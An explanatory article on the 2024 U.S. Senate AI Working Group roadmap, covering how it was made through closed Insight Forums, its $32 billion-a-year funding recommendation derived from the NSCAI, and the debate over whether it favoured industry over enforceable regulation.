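# The 2024 Senate AI roadmap: its $32 billion a year and the charge that it favoured industry

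## What the roadmap was and how it was made

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (the roadmap) is a 31-page set of AI policy recommendations to the Senate's committees, which four U.S. senators published on 15 May 2024. Two were Democrats, Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Two were Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They worked as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (AI Working Group), which the press also called the "AI Gang". The roadmap's best-known recommendation is at least $32 billion a year in federal money for AI work outside defense. The senators took that figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal body chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

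Advocacy groups accused the senators of offering the AI industry public money while putting off rules that a regulator or court can enforce. The senators replied that the committees were always meant to write the laws.

### How the Senate writes laws and spends money

Part of the dispute is about what a majority leader can do. According to the U.S. Senate's *Majority and Minority Leaders*, the leader works with committee chairs to schedule business on the floor, where the full chamber debates and votes. The presiding officer also calls on the leader first when several senators want to speak, so the leader can offer amendments before other senators. Schumer held the post until January 2025, when John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took over.

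These are mostly powers over the timetable. Committees, each with its own policy area, do most of the drafting and redrafting of bills. A new bill normally goes to the committee whose area it touches, and the chair decides whether to take it up. If the chair does, the committee may hold hearings with witnesses and then "mark up" the bill, which means amending the text and voting on whether to send it to the floor. Senators can try to bypass a committee, but the U.S. Senate describes that as the exception. If the Senate passes the bill, the House must pass the same text before it goes to the president. AI fits no single committee, and the AI Working Group gave this as a reason for its existence.

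*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of law. An authorization sets up or continues a programme, sometimes with a ceiling on later spending, but provides no money. An appropriation allows an agency to spend. If Congress passed a bill creating the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers shared computing power and data, the programme would still need an appropriation.

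Congress makes most of these spending decisions one fiscal year at a time. The federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, according to the Senate's glossary entry *fiscal year*. Fiscal year 2025 therefore began four and a half months after the roadmap came out. Congress can also add money partway through a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* gives natural disasters and urgent military operations as typical reasons. Backers of an emergency appropriation also benefit because Congress exempts it from the agreed annual budget caps.

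The roadmap was a set of recommendations with no legal force, and committee chairs were free to ignore them. It was not a bill, an authorization or an appropriation.

### From the April plan to the briefings

Schumer began with something closer to a regulatory proposal. He announced a framework of four "guardrails", called Who, Where, How and Protect, on 13 April 2023, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *AI … Is Here To Stay* (2023). The first three were meant to inform users and give the government the data it needed to regulate, and Protect was meant to align AI systems with American values. The Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, also included one concrete duty: companies would have to let independent experts review and test AI technologies before a public release or update, and give users access to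 the results. Schumer promised to develop "a comprehensive legislative proposal" with the relevant committees.

By June the effort had four senators behind it. In a letter of 6 June, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) invited all their colleagues to three senators-only briefings, on the current state of AI, on its frontier and American leadership, and on its use by the military and intelligence agencies. The intelligence briefing, which was classified, took place on 11 July, with Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks among the speakers, according to Akin's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023). A session with government scientists followed on 26 July, as the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023) reported. (The roadmap's introduction has the briefings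 "culminating" in the classified one. It was in fact the second of the three.)

On 21 June, between the first and second briefings, Schumer gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and replaced the April guardrails with the SAFE Innovation framework. Senate Democrats published the transcript as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. Innovation was to be the "north star". SAFE stood for security, which covered both foreign threats and workers' jobs; accountability, for harms such as biased hiring and the unpaid use of creators' work; foundations, meaning democracy and elections; and explainability, meaning that users could find out why a system gave a particular answer. Schumer still spoke of explainability as a requirement on companies.

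Schumer also said in the speech that committees must remain "the key drivers" of Congress's response to AI, and that a new series of expert meetings, the AI Insight Forums, would supplement their work. The senators later cited this division of labour in their defence. Schumer also promised to work hard on "comprehensive legislation".

### Nine Insight Forums

The forums ran from September to December 2023 and drew more than 150 experts. The last column below comes from the senators' own summaries in the roadmap's appendix.

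| Date (2023) | Forum | A point from the senators' summary |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural Forum | All attendees saw an important role for government in fostering innovation and setting guardrails |
| 24 October | Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | All attendees backed federal research spending at or above the NSCAI's levels |
| 1 November | AI and the Workforce | Many urged employers to start training staff to use AI |
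| 1 November | High Impact Uses of AI | Some wanted tests for civil rights and safety effects before deployment |
| 8 November | Elections and Democracy | Proposals included watermarks on AI-made content and voter education |
| 8 November | Privacy and Liability | Some said a national privacy standard would give developers legal certainty and protect consumers |
| 29 November | Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | Many said transparency about how companies build and deploy AI would allow effective oversight |
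| 6 December | Safeguarding Against AI Risks | Participants differed widely on catastrophic risk but mostly agreed on the need for more research |
| 6 December | National Security | Participants agreed that staying ahead of adversaries would take robust investment |

Most Senate hearings are open to the public. Committees close them only in rare cases, usually to discuss national security, according to the U.S. Senate. The Insight Forums were all private, whatever the subject. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) reported that 22 guests attended the first forum, which was held in two closed sessions without the press.

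The forums also differed from hearings in who could speak. At a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses for five minutes each, which Schumer thought too slow and scattered for a subject that Congress barely knew. He wanted the experts to argue with one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him in 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained after the first forum that her colleagues had to sit and "ask no questions". Senators and their staff could attend all the forums, but only the four hosts could ask questions, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

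Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reconstructed the sessions largely from interviews with participants. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He opened the eighth by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds they put on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) ending in disaster or going well. The meetings also got shorter, from six hours for the first to three for the second and two for the fourth, which had sixteen speakers. One of them, the racial equity consultant Dominique Harrison, told Miller that there had not been time to raise her hand again on discrimination in lending.

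Senators' attendance also fell. More than 65 came to the first forum, but Miller listed two at the eighth and five at the ninth, not counting the hosts.

The hosts put collections of participants' written statements online, including the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. But the summaries in the roadmap don't attribute anything to named speakers, so outsiders depend on what participants chose to tell reporters about the discussion itself.

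### Publication

After the last two forums, on 6 December, Rounds told the press that it was time for the committees "to actually step in". The roadmap appeared five months later, and by then Schumer no longer planned a single large proposal. On the day of the first forum he had still intended to create a comprehensive plan, The Washington Times (2023) reported. In early May 2024, according to FedScoop's *Schumer says AI roadmap coming soon from Senate working group*, he said the Senate was "not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan". Committees, which had been part of the design since 2023, would turn different parts of the roadmap into bills at their own pace.

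Schumer presented the roadmap on the Senate floor on 15 May. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*. He hoped Congress would pass some legislation by the end of the year. The Rules Committee, which handles federal elections, was marking up three bills on AI and elections that day.

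### What the document contains

The roadmap's recommendations take up pages 5 to 20, and an appendix with the forum guest lists and summaries fills pages 22 to 30. Accounts give its length as either about 20 pages or 31, depending on whether they count the appendix. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the recommendations into requests for funding, new legislation and further study. The senators cited six pending bills by number. One was their own S. 3050, and they backed its proposed study of gaps in financial regulation.

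The eight policy areas have the same titles as the second to ninth forums. The first and longest is "Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI". In it, the senators encouraged the executive branch and the Appropriations Committee to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible" through the normal budget process. They asked for emergency appropriations to fill the gap until then. On the Senate floor, Schumer shortened this to a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding". The priorities for the emergency money include a research effort across federal agencies, accounts that Congress had created in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 but not fully funded, and NAIRR, which the senators wanted Congress to authorize by passing the CREATE AI Act. They also asked for money for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, and for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.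 A separate list covers defense projects but gives no dollar amount.

The senators spoke favourably of a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics record how automation affects jobs, including how many it displaces and creates. They also encouraged legislation on retraining workers.

"High Impact Uses of AI" deals with areas such as health care, housing and finance. The senators started from the view that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and they encouraged committees to look for gaps and fill them as needed. They also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, which they described as a widespread practice of the Chinese Communist Party.

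A single page covers elections, privacy and liability. The senators encouraged committees and companies to advance watermarking and other ways of tracing where AI-made election content comes from. They supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should address, including data minimization (collecting no more than a service needs) and data brokers. They also asked committees to consider whether developers, deployers and users need new or clearer standards of responsibility for harm.

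The section on transparency and copyright says committees should consider whether people need a law against AI using their name, image, likeness or voice without permission, a recommendation that mattered to performers. On copyright itself, the senators mostly pointed to forthcoming reports from the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office.

In "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", the senators first encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fall short of industry standards. They then asked committees to consider a "risk regime" that would tie oversight to what a system can do. Some forum participants had proposed other triggers for oversight, such as the amount of computation behind a model. As part of this work, the committees were to develop a framework specifying when the government should require a model to be evaluated before release.

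The roadmap's last section is about national security. The senators asked committees to work out when, if ever, the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems, and when it should treat a system as classified because of the danger it would pose in an adversary's hands. They also wanted a better definition of artificial general intelligence, with estimates of its likelihood and risks. The section also covers security clearances for AI specialists, AI's energy use, and the use of AI to manage space debris.

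## What critics charged and how the senators and their supporters answered

Advocacy groups and trade associations began publishing their reactions on the day the roadmap came out. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected twenty statements in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found that civil society's reactions were, with some exceptions, "almost uniformly negative". Technology companies and their trade associations were mostly pleased. The critics objected to how the senators had gathered advice, how long they had taken and what the roadmap said.

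### The closed forums and their guests

Complaints about secrecy began before the forums. In June 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that assesses governments' AI policies, wrote to Schumer to object to the senators-only briefings. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," it wrote, according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*. The group wanted public hearings and argued that if senators had learned of risks from AI systems, they should put them on the public record. After the roadmap appeared, the group's president, Merve Hickok, said the outcome was no surprise and that "the powerful had their way, the public was ignored".

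Others objected to who took part in the forums. The day before the first one, the campaign group Accountable Tech circulated a memo, *The need for increased scrutiny ahead of Senate's first AI Insight Forum* (2023), which called closed meetings with technology chiefs "a worrying sign of what's to come". The group expected the companies to use the forum to promote self-regulation. Fortune (2023) noted that many of the invited executives had a history of welcoming regulation in public while their lobbyists fought it in private. In its statement on the roadmap, Accountable Tech (2024) called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry" and said companies had "played an outsized role" in the result.

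The invitation to Hoan Ton-That, then chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, drew particular anger. Critics accused the company of training its system on people's faces without their consent. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, compared the invitation to "inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety". The Washington Examiner reported the dispute in *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, and Schumer did not answer its questions about the invitation.

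The fullest version of this complaint is in the shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), which Friends of the Earth, AI Now, Accountable Tech and ten other groups wrote in reply to the roadmap. They said 41% of forum participants had ties to the tech industry. They also said the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of police technology, and the one on national security included no critics of the technology used to police migrants. Nasser Eledroos of the racial justice group Color of Change, which had a seat at one forum, said many of the groups behind the shadow report never got a seat at any.

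Schumer answered in his floor speech of 15 May that the forums were "designed to be balanced". He said the senators needed to hear from the companies that run AI systems, and that leaders from civil rights groups, labor and the creative industries were "sitting right next to them". According to Senate Democrats' transcript, more than 70 senators came to at least one forum. Schumer had also defended the format after the first session, saying that the guests "talked to each other unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*).

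Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House on AI, saw merit in both positions before the forums began. He told VentureBeat that people speak more directly when they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said". This lack of accountability also weakens Schumer's defence, because outsiders can count the guests but can't easily check whose arguments the senators took up.

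### Lobbying outside the forums

The shadow report presented the forums as only part of the industry's influence. It cited $64 million in 2023 federal lobbying by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector to Schumer, and a New York Post count of more than 80 former Schumer staffers who went on to work with large tech companies. These figures show that the industry had access, but the lobbying total isn't limited to AI, and none of the three connects a company's request to a line in the roadmap.

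The number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to data from the watchdog OpenSecrets in Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. Not all of them spoke for the tech industry. They included AARP, which represents older Americans.

Politico described a more organized effort in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, published in May 2024. IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico reported that key lawmakers had already softened their warnings. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte,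 the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing the most advanced models "the wrong path". Young, one of the roadmap's four senators, told Politico that the more people learned about some of these models, the more comfortable they were with what the government had already done.

This reporting covered AI lobbying in general and doesn't show who influenced the roadmap, but it does show that companies could press their case without a seat at a forum. Lawmakers and lobbyists later judged the industry's efforts a success because no bill to regulate AI was moving, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Spending on AI lobbying kept rising and reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026).

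### "A stalling tactic"

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, made the best-known accusation when they wrote in an institute statement that the nine forums "functioned as a stalling tactic". They argued that researchers had already documented AI's harms and proposed remedies, and that in 2023 there was momentum to act on them. In their view, the forums diverted that momentum into closed meetings, and by the time the senators published their proposals, the chance of passing laws was "swiftly closing".

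Kak and West were describing an effect, which could be real even if nobody planned it. Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab, another of the shadow report's writers, went further in Hendrix (2024), *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*. She said companies had "bought a crucial period of time" and described the whole process as corporate capture. That is a claim about intent, which needs stronger evidence than lobbying totals and donations.

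The shadow report also blamed Schumer personally. It noted that he controlled the floor schedule but, after a year of urgent speeches, had brought no AI bills to the floor. It said he had done the same in 2022, when he declined to schedule votes on antitrust bills that a supermajority of lawmakers supported.

Fortune columnist Sage Lazzaro argued that the senators had contradicted themselves by forming a special group because AI didn't fit any single committee, then handing the work to committees a year later. In *Senate AI group punts on regulation while urging the government to spend* (2024), Lazzaro concluded that the senators thought "billions in taxpayer funding can't wait" but regulation could wait. Venkatasubramanian said he felt "betrayed" because he and other AI ethicists had taken part in good faith despite their worries about industry influence.

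Schumer rejected the charge at the press conference on 15 May. "We're not deferring or delaying," he said, according to The Hill. "We always thought the committees should be the next logical step." He expected "a good number" of committees, though not all, to produce bipartisan bills that Congress could pass before the end of 2024. He also gave a practical reason in FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*: anything Congress did on AI "has to be bipartisan and it's going to be done by the committees".

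His June 2023 speech and Young's statement to VentureBeat before the first forum both support him on who was to write the laws. Young said the format would keep the committees "in the driver's seat when it comes to the legislative outcomes".

Schumer's case is weaker on timing. In June 2023 he argued that ordinary hearings were too slow because "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new", as Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023) reported. In May 2024 he used the same fact to justify patience, telling The New York Times, in remarks that Lazzaro quoted, that AI was "changing too quickly" for regulation to be easy and that "We didn't want to rush this."

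After publishing the roadmap, Schumer met the committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the full Senate, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Eledroos asked why he couldn't have done that "seven, eight months ago", after the first forum. The senators' point about committees doesn't answer this, because if committees were always going to write the laws, they could have started during the forums.

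Schumer replied that they had. On 15 May he listed work by the Commerce Committee on AI innovation, by the Homeland Security Committee on AI in the federal workforce and by the Armed Services Committee on AI in the military, as well as that day's election bills. Two months later he told the Senate it was making "important progress" on AI legislation and cited action the day before in the Commerce and Homeland Security committees, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*.

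Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher and a guest at the first forum, told Roll Call that she had never expected the group to advance specific legislation in an election year when voters cared mostly about inflation and the economy. She called the roadmap "a guidance document" for senators, many of whom would soon face voters. But she thought it should have dealt with AI in criminal justice and with apps that track women's health and abortion access.

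### Detailed on money, vague on protection

Many critics would have objected less to the closed-door meetings if the roadmap had proposed firm rules. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Miller and Hendrix that it was a roadmap for developing AI, not regulating it. Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, called it "a warmed-over white paper" that asked Congress to "consider" or "explore" protections while calling for huge public investment in the tech industry's priorities. The Hill reported that Kak, speaking on the day of its release, had looked for legislative proposals and found "a lot of 'send to committee to consider'".

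Alondra Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 set of principles covering safety, discrimination, privacy, notice and access to a human decision-maker. She objected partly to the roadmap as a starting point for negotiations. Bills usually lose their stronger provisions late in negotiations, but she wrote that the roadmap "starts where many attempts at landmark legislation end". Committees would begin with a text that the four senators had already cut down to what both parties could accept.

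Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) picked out a sentence in which the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact, meaning that a system can disadvantage one group even when nobody intends it to. Venzke thought this far too weak, since the problem was well documented. Tenant-screening systems, for example, attach criminal or eviction records to the wrong people because their names are similar, and Black and Latino renters suffer most from these errors. The ACLU wanted the law to require:

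- notice to people when AI helps make a decision about them
- audits of automated decision systems
- action to reduce any discrimination that the audits find
- withdrawal of systems whose operators can't fix them
- a way to challenge a decision, including a human alternative

Venzke also objected that the senators supported more money for military and intelligence AI with almost no mandatory safeguards. AI Now saw the $32 billion itself as a risk because it might strengthen the companies that already own the infrastructure.

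Schumer answered that innovation has two parts: "transformational innovation", which might produce a cure for cancer, and "sustainable innovation", which meant guardrails against harms such as bias and job losses. He said the roadmap balanced the two and advocated "a host of regulatory recommendations". He also defended compromise, arguing that only a bipartisan bill could pass and that "getting nothing done is a worse alternative".

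His supporters in industry instead liked the lack of mandates. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, praised the senators for avoiding "AI scaremongering" and a single federal AI regulator, though he agreed that there was "lots of work to be done filling in the details". Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that some problems may need new regulation, but that Congress can deal with many others by setting guidelines or rewarding good practice. Her example was a House bill to support technologies that protect people's privacy. She thought the European Union had regulated too strictly and now feared it could not catch up with the American economy.

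IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, welcomed the roadmap's focus on innovation and its call for a federal privacy law. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations. Richards (2024) openly listed those that matched the Chamber's own requests: NAIRR, full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act, a search for gaps in existing law, and easier immigration for skilled workers. But the Chamber thought the senators had not set out a coherent international strategy or shown how the government would obtain enough AI expertise.

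Venkatasubramanian took the praise as evidence against the roadmap, since it came from groups that he said had been "implacably opposed to any kind of AI governance". That description doesn't fit every group that praised it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a nonprofit that wants safeguards against AI's harms, called the roadmap's coverage of current harms and emerging threats "an impressive achievement". Like other supporters, it had got something it wanted, having earlier helped organize a letter from more than 90 organizations, companies and universities asking for full funding of AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

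Some critics gave the senators partial credit. In Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*, the consumer group's president, Robert Weissman, said they had done "a good job of highlighting key issues" but had endorsed few specific solutions. Public Knowledge, which campaigns on technology and copyright, valued the forums for educating senators. Its president, Chris Lewis, welcomed the attention to discrimination, privacy and deepfakes. But he found too little on competition, nothing on fair use (the copyright rule that allows some uses without permission) and no plan for lasting oversight. His group wanted an expert digital regulator to provide that oversight.

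Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, attended the first forum and later became more critical of the roadmap. Her first statement called it "a first small step" and praised its support for data minimization and for giving workers a say in AI policy, but warned that its focus on industry overshadowed real harms. She later told Roll Call that it dealt "almost solely" with the investment needed to bolster Big Tech.

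### What the shadow report asked for

EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates released the shadow report on 20 May, five days after the roadmap (EPIC, 2024). They gathered 206 articles, books and reports on AI's harms, some more than a decade old, to show that Congress could have acted before the forums started. They asked for enforceable laws in eleven areas. They did not respond to the senators' recommendations one by one because they thought that would be "futile" given how the senators had produced them.

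| Area | What the groups wanted |
|---|---|
| Racial justice | Measures against biased systems, and a say for affected communities in whether AI is used |
| Immigration | Protection from abusive AI surveillance |
| Accountability | Proper validation and testing of AI systems |
| Labor | Decision-making power for workers over AI in their jobs |
| Privacy | Enforced limits on data collection |
| Competition | Full use of competition law against tech monopolies |
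| Consumers | Protection from biased, deceptive or unsafe products |
| Democracy | Safeguards for democratic processes and public services |
| Industrial policy | Public money that serves the public, not company profits |
| Poverty | Protection of opportunities for low-income people |
| Climate | Limits on AI's energy use and on climate disinformation |

Several of these entries are as general as anything in the roadmap, but the groups were more specific and more radical in the accompanying chapters. They called for suspending the use of AI in policing and immigration enforcement until it met essential safeguards, and for breaking up monopolistic tech companies. Neither demand had much chance of winning support from a bipartisan group whose stated priority was innovation.

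The two documents are most alike on public investment. When Justin Hendrix suggested that the groups' language on the CHIPS Act and NAIRR wasn't far from the senators', Eledroos agreed there was "a lot more alignment there". West was more sceptical and wanted the government to explain what AI was for before it spent billions on it. She had heard nothing from the senators by the time of that interview, published on 26 May.

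### Too little about catastrophe, or too much

The Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, had a separate complaint. "The roadmap has no destination," said its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024). He accepted that Congress had needed to learn more about the dangers in 2023, and his group had drafted a bill for that purpose. The Responsible Advanced AI Act would have created a federal office with authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. But a year later, the senators were still asking committees to analyze the risks and had drafted no legislation.

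Green-Lowe was as impatient as the groups behind the shadow report, but his priorities were different. Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, who helped write the shadow report, complained to Hendrix that the AI debate had been "stuck in a conversation about existential threats" when Congress could be holding hearings on what agencies were already buying. The roadmap's introduction does refer to "potential doomsday scenarios", so Roll Call's report that it made no mention of extinction risks is a little too strong.

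Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center, thought the senators had taken such scenarios too seriously. He liked the plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects, but objected to provisions designed for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". His examples were possible export controls on AI systems and a secrecy regime modelled on the one for nuclear weapons data. The senators had only asked committees to work out when such measures might be justified. Mittelsteadt saw these requests as the start of new government powers, unlike Green-Lowe, whose complaint was that a year had passed without a bill.

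Other free-market critics were mainly relieved. The subtitle of Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024) was "It could have been a lot worse." The libertarian magazine was glad that the senators had neither imposed new rules nor copied the European Union's AI Act. It was less keen on the $32 billion, since Goldman Sachs had projected that private spending on AI could reach $200 billion by 2025.

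In *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, welcomed the same omissions. Citing the policy analyst Adam Thierer, it noted that the senators had largely avoided a new AI agency, mandatory licences and compulsory audits, which had been prominent in earlier debates. It called this "a more sensible approach to AI policy" that had emerged since the forums began, a period in which Kak and West saw a retreat from regulation.

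## Where the $32 billion came from and what was spent

Congress set up the NSCAI, the source of the senators' $32 billion figure, in 2018 to study AI as a national security issue. The commission's fifteen members were technologists, business executives, academics and national security specialists. In March 2021 they published a 750-page report, according to Peterson's *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (2021).

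### Five doublings

The recommendation appears in the NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the report's action plan for research. The commission put federal spending on non-defense AI research and development at about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. It asked Congress to double that amount each year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives the steps: $2 billion in fiscal 2022, then $4 billion, $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion. That makes five doublings:

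$1 billion × 2⁵ = $32 billion

Doubling in each of the six years from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2026 would have produced $64 billion. The schedule reaches $32 billion because it skips fiscal 2021, for which the Trump administration had already proposed $1.5 billion.

The commission named agencies that would share the money but did not divide it among them in its table, and it described all the figures in a footnote as initial estimates. The $32 billion is best understood as the end point of a growth rate rather than the cost of a list of projects. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding* reported that AI research funding would come close to federal spending on biomedical research.

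Some of the money would have gone through the National Technology Foundation, a new agency the commission proposed to help turn research into working technology. Its budget was to reach $20 billion by fiscal 2026 and cover seven fields besides AI, including biotechnology and quantum computing. The two sums overlap, so they can't be added together.

The commissioners thought federal research funding was not keeping up with AI. Companies were drawing professors and graduate students out of universities, too few new specialists were entering the field, and technical and ethical standards lagged behind the technology. They also expected AI to speed up research in other sciences.

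In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy defense secretary, also cited competition with China, which they said aimed to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs. They therefore presented public research money partly as a counterweight to large companies. AI Now later feared that the money would strengthen those companies.

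Schmidt and Work put the total at $40 billion, which matches the $32 billion plus the $8 billion the table lists for defense research. They called it "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

### What the senators asked for

The commission's recommendation had a deadline of fiscal 2026, which would begin less than seventeen months after the roadmap came out. The Senate AI Working Group changed this to "as soon as possible". It also wanted the money for "(non-defense) AI innovation", a looser category than the commission's research and development.

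Non-defense spending on AI research reached about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024), and only about $1.8 billion of that went to projects whose main subject was AI. The $32 billion target was nearly eleven times total spending, so reaching it would take another $29 billion a year. Spending in fiscal 2023 was only about a quarter below the $4 billion in the commission's schedule, but the schedule then rose to $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion.

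Congress had also capped its annual spending for the next two fiscal years. Ambrose thought large increases would be very difficult without special measures, which explains the senators' interest in emergency appropriations. Schumer had helped arrange similar emergency funding for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. "We do believe it's emergency funding," he said at the press conference on 15 May. "We're going to figure out the best way to get it done."

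Schumer also expected defense spending "probably about as large as the non-defense", which would bring the total to about $64 billion a year. The commission had proposed far less for defense research: $8 billion, a quarter of its non-defense figure.

The senators recommended an annual total of $32 billion, which would include the roughly $3 billion that agencies were already spending. Schumer's talk of a "surge" on the Senate floor misleadingly made it sound like a single sum of new money. Peterson had made a similar mistake in 2021 by describing the commission's $40 billion as "additional" spending. Most of the $32 billion was for research and for the equipment, data and training that research needs. Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* described the money as being for "AI systems", which could suggest that the government would mainly be buying software.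 The roadmap was not an appropriation, so it gave no agency any money.

### Who would have received it

Evan Greer of Fight for the Future told Roll Call that the senators wanted to pour tax dollars into AI for the military and "private sector profiteering". On the non-defense side, however, the first recipients would have been government agencies and the programmes they run. Ambrose listed these priorities for the emergency money:

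- a joint research effort by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and other agencies
- NAIRR, and the NSF's National AI Research Institutes, which are groups of universities and their partners
- parts of the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded, such as the NSF's technology directorate, Energy Department work on computing and microelectronics, and regional technology hubs
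- scientific data in a form that AI systems can use
- "AI Grand Challenge" programmes, some of them aimed at transforming science, engineering or medicine
- NIST's AI programmes and overdue work on its buildings
- a test bed where NIST and the Energy Department would use AI to find new materials

The senators stretched the commission's idea of AI research far enough to include building work. Companies could have competed for part of the money, but it would be odd to call the list a grant to AI companies. The NSCAI wanted its National Technology Foundation to fund "academic and private-sector researchers, nonprofits, and consortia", and wanted part of it to take proposals from industry, as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does.

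AI Now worried more about who owns the infrastructure than about who wins the grants. A university with an AI grant needs chips or cloud computing, and it will often get them from a few large companies. The National AI Research Resource is the clearest test of this concern because its purpose is to provide computing. Congress ordered the groundwork for it in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence suggested $30 million a year for the next stage.

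The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. It combined government supercomputers with computing and other help donated by companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. Because the companies' help was donated, the pilot was hardly a subsidy to them, but it did introduce researchers to their products. A permanent NAIRR with a large budget could become a paying customer. The CREATE AI Act, which the senators had endorsed, would have made NAIRR permanent by law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but Congress did not pass it before the term ended in January 2025. House members reintroduced it in 2025.

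The Energy Department's budget offers firmer evidence that public research money reaches suppliers. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for new AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. The department was already beginning to invest in cloud computing with separate funds. It also includes commercial AI tools bought for its own staff in its AI total. None of this shows what share goes to the largest companies, but AI Now was right that some of the money would flow to industry even if every grant went to a university or a national laboratory.

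The NSCAI proposed some protection against paying for work that companies would do anyway. It wanted to spread the money across many agencies and favour subjects that "may not receive significant private-sector investment", such as privacy, testing AI systems and judging their risks. These priorities don't affect who sells researchers their computing.

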